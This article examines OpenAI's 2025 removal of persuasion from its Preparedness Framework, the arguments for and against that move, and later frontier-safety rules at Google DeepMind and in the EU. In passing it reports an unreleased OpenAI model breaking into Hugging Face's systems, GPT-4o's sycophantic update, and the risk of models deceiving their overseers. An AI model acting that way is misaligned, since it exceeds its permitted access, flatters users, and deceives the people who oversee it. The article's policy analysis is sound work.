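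Severity is probably the main obstacle. In 2023, OpenAI had explained the High level by its possible effects on elections and democracy, which aren't measured in deaths or dollars. Fraud losses can be measured in dollars, but the threshold is very high. A scam that took $5,000 from each victim would need 40 million victims to reach $200 billion.

OpenAI had tracked persuasion under its 2023 framework even though the threshold was hardly different then. It then began applying the definition strictly to each category and added the requirement that the harm be sudden or irreversible. A slow loss of trust in public debate would meet that requirement only if nobody could feasibly reverse it.

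### Why not a research category?

In the same revision, OpenAI created a second list, called research categories, for capabilities that fall short of the five criteria but might still contribute to severe harm. The company promises to work out how each could cause harm, develop better measurements and publish summaries of its findings where feasible. It moved nuclear and radiological threats to this list, along with two parts of the old autonomy category.

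OpenAI did not make persuasion a research category, and this is the least well explained part of the change. A research category was the obvious place for it if the problem was that tests measure persuasion badly, since OpenAI describes some of these categories as areas that need more work "before they can be rigorously measured". Leaving persuasion off both the tracked and research lists makes sense only if OpenAI had concluded that it could not cause severe harm as the framework defines it, or that the framework was the wrong tool for it. The passage on persuasion suggests the second explanation, since it says that many of the challenges need solutions "at a systemic or societal level".

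OpenAI kept two parts of the 2023 framework's persuasion category, social engineering and deception, under other names. The new framework includes social engineering under long-range autonomy, where a model might need to trick someone to complete a cyberattack. It includes deception under "undermining safeguards", where the people deceived are the model's own overseers. OpenAI thus still covers manipulation as a step towards some other disaster, but dropped cases in which changing people's minds is itself the harm.

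### A rating like GPT-4o's is no longer possible

The revision also removed the Low and Medium levels, leaving only High and Critical. Even if OpenAI had kept persuasion as a category, it could have said only that GPT-4o was below High, not that it was "borderline Medium".

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the first under the new rules, states that neither model reaches High in any of the three remaining categories. That statement doesn't distinguish a model far below High from one that narrowly misses it.

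By the time OpenAI revised its framework, the old levels no longer distinguished between models on persuasion. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the revision, lists six OpenAI releases with published results: GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. All six were rated Medium for persuasion. Over the same months, the highest payment rate in the money game rose from 26% for o1-preview to 79% for o3-mini, both without safeguards. Either the game was a poor measure of persuasion or the scale was too coarse to register a large change. Either problem is a reason to repair the system, though OpenAI could also see it as a reason to abandon the ratings.

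### What OpenAI relies on instead

OpenAI named several replacements:

- **Usage policies** forbid people to use its products for political campaigning or lobbying.
- **The Model Spec**, its published rules for how models should behave, prohibits using them to manipulate political views, and OpenAI says it builds in safeguards to support this.
- **Investigations** look for misuse after release, including covert influence operations.
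- **Research** continues on how persuasive its models are and how they affect users' emotional well-being.
- **Outside work** includes a seat on the steering committee of C2PA, an industry group that sets standards for labelling where media came from, and support for state bills on the subject in Florida and California.

Most of these measures were not new. The campaigning ban already applied to GPT-4o, and the deep research and GPT-4.5 cards both list training on political persuasion tasks, monitoring and investigations of influence operations. OpenAI had used these measures alongside the ratings, and in April 2025 it kept them and dropped the ratings. A High rating could previously hold up a release, but now no level of persuasiveness does.

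Investigations do have an advantage over tests, since OpenAI learned about repeated exposure and emotional reliance from real operations, and no survey experiment had shown either one. But the company sees only what happens on its own platform. Once a propagandist copies an article into a newsletter or a social network, OpenAI can't easily tell who reads it or whether it works. Also, by the time investigators notice a campaign, some of its audience has already seen it.

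Labels of origin work better for fake photographs and recordings than for the written persuasion that gave GPT-4o its Medium rating. An article on immigration loses any attached label when someone pastes the text elsewhere. It may also be persuasive because its arguments are good, which a label wouldn't change.

### The case for removal

OpenAI's own argument is brief, but others have added to it. An AI safety researcher from outside the company told Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, that terms of service seemed a reasonable way to handle disinformation and other malicious persuasion. He thought the risk was more amorphous and ambivalent than that of a model helping with a chemical attack or a cyberattack.

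People have reason to be ambivalent about persuasive chatbots. Plenty want one that can talk a friend out of a delusion, whereas almost nobody wants one that is good at explaining how to make nerve gas. Goldman and Kahn cite work at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories. A developer that held back a model for being too persuasive would also keep people from using it this way.

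Persuasion also depends less on any single model. A novice might need help from the most advanced systems to synthesise a pathogen, but a propagandist can fill a website with slanted articles using a free model that fits on a laptop. Outside experiments found that such models write nearly as persuasively as the best ones, so the supply of political messages would barely have changed if OpenAI had withheld a model in 2025. This argument is good for articles but weaker for conversation, where the leading models' advantage over people is much larger.

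Shyam Krishna, who works on AI policy at RAND Europe, told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its ordinary usage rules. He said it remained to be seen how this would work in politics, because AI's persuasive power there was "still a contested issue".

### The critics

Courtney Radsch, who studies AI ethics at Brookings and other institutions, told Goldman and Kahn that the change was an example of the technology industry's "hubris". She thought it ignored context, since persuasion might be extremely dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, or those living under authoritarian governments. OpenAI's tests had never looked at any of these groups. The new criteria can also miss severe harm to a few people, because they add up deaths and financial damage across a population.

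Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that makes tools to counter AI-manipulated media, called the downgrade a mistake "given the increasing persuasive power of LLMs". He wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. The public evidence isn't enough to tell. The rating had never cost OpenAI a sale, since every model passed, but a future High rating might have.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology was pleased that companies published their thinking at all, but she told Goldman and Kahn it would be troubling if they demoted particular risks just as their systems were "inching up" on them. The test results partly support her concern. Scores on the writing tests had levelled off, but less than two months before OpenAI dropped the category, GPT-4.5 got the highest score in the codeword game of any model the company had released.

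Other complaints that month concerned different parts of the revision. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was glad to see the framework updated but objected that it no longer required tests of fine-tuned models. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, attacked a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable ones.

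Goldman and Kahn quote no reply from OpenAI to these criticisms, so its answer has to come from the framework. There, OpenAI said that the policy was reserved for a narrow class of disasters and that other teams would deal with the rest. This partly answers Etzioni, because the company never claimed that persuasion was harmless. But Bogen could accept all of that and still ask why OpenAI stopped publishing the scores. Running the existing tests on each new model would have taken little effort and would have let outsiders see whether persuasiveness was rising.

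### Did the removal matter for sycophancy?

Later in April 2025, OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* lists several OpenAI moves that had worried safety experts in the months before the update, including the removal of "mass manipulation" and a reported cut in safety testing time.

The old category would probably not have caught the problem, despite the suggestive order of events, because none of its tests checked whether a model agreed too readily with the user. A broader version might have caught it if OpenAI had followed up its February remarks about emotional reliance with a test of long relationships with a chatbot.

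Sycophancy has since become a standard concern in OpenAI's system cards, and the *GPT-5 System Card* reports progress in reducing it. But this work is not part of the Preparedness Framework, under which OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High for biology and chemistry. It also does not protect people who read propaganda that someone else produced with the model.

### The framework since then

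In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework again. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons, neither of them persuasion. One unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, Astra, showed signs of reaching the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), models were approaching or reaching thresholds that OpenAI had mostly imagined in 2023.

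The episode shows how a tracked category can lead OpenAI to act. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that, after the warning about Astra, OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold. It also made close monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which takes roughly 20% more computing. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman had described thresholds and the responses they trigger as one of the 2025 policy's two key parts. An alarmingly persuasive model would trigger none of those responses.

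OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September 2026, confirmed that Astra had reached Critical for cybersecurity and still cited the April 2025 framework as the standard. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes safety work from research to public release. It has sections on sandboxes, alignment tests and misuse, but none on persuasion.

### Manipulation in Google's framework and the European code

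By contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the counterpart of OpenAI's policy, in September 2025. A model reaches the critical level if, over the course of its interactions with people, it can systematically and substantially change their beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations in a way that could reasonably lead to severe, large-scale harm.

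This differs usefully from OpenAI's 2023 scale, which compared a model with human persuaders but didn't specify the resulting harm. Google DeepMind includes harm in its definition, so a model that was only very good at selling harmless products wouldn't qualify. The wording is still vague, since "substantially" has no number attached. But it shows that a leading developer could include manipulation in a framework for severe risks five months after OpenAI had left persuasion out of one.

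The European Union made persuasion harder for OpenAI to set aside. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Like OpenAI's critics, some members of the European Parliament complained during drafting that tests for disinformation and threats to democracy were becoming optional. The final text nevertheless names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess. This risk covers the use of persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to distort what large populations or important decision-makers believe and do.

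OpenAI signed the code, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out risk tiers for the code's four risks: cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The framework also follows the code's sequence of identifying a risk, analysing it and deciding whether it is acceptable. OpenAI has therefore committed to sorting models by how manipulative they are, although it no longer tracks persuasion as a catastrophic risk in a separate framework.

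The two systems only partly overlap. The old category included honest argument, so a model could be rated Medium for writing good op-eds. The European category covers distortion, which is closer to what most people fear but requires a judgement about when persuasion becomes manipulation. Under the code, a developer sends its full model report to the EU's AI Office and publishes a summary only where that is needed to assess or reduce the risk. European officials may therefore learn more about how manipulative OpenAI's newest models are than the public learned about GPT-4o, while the public may learn less than it did then.
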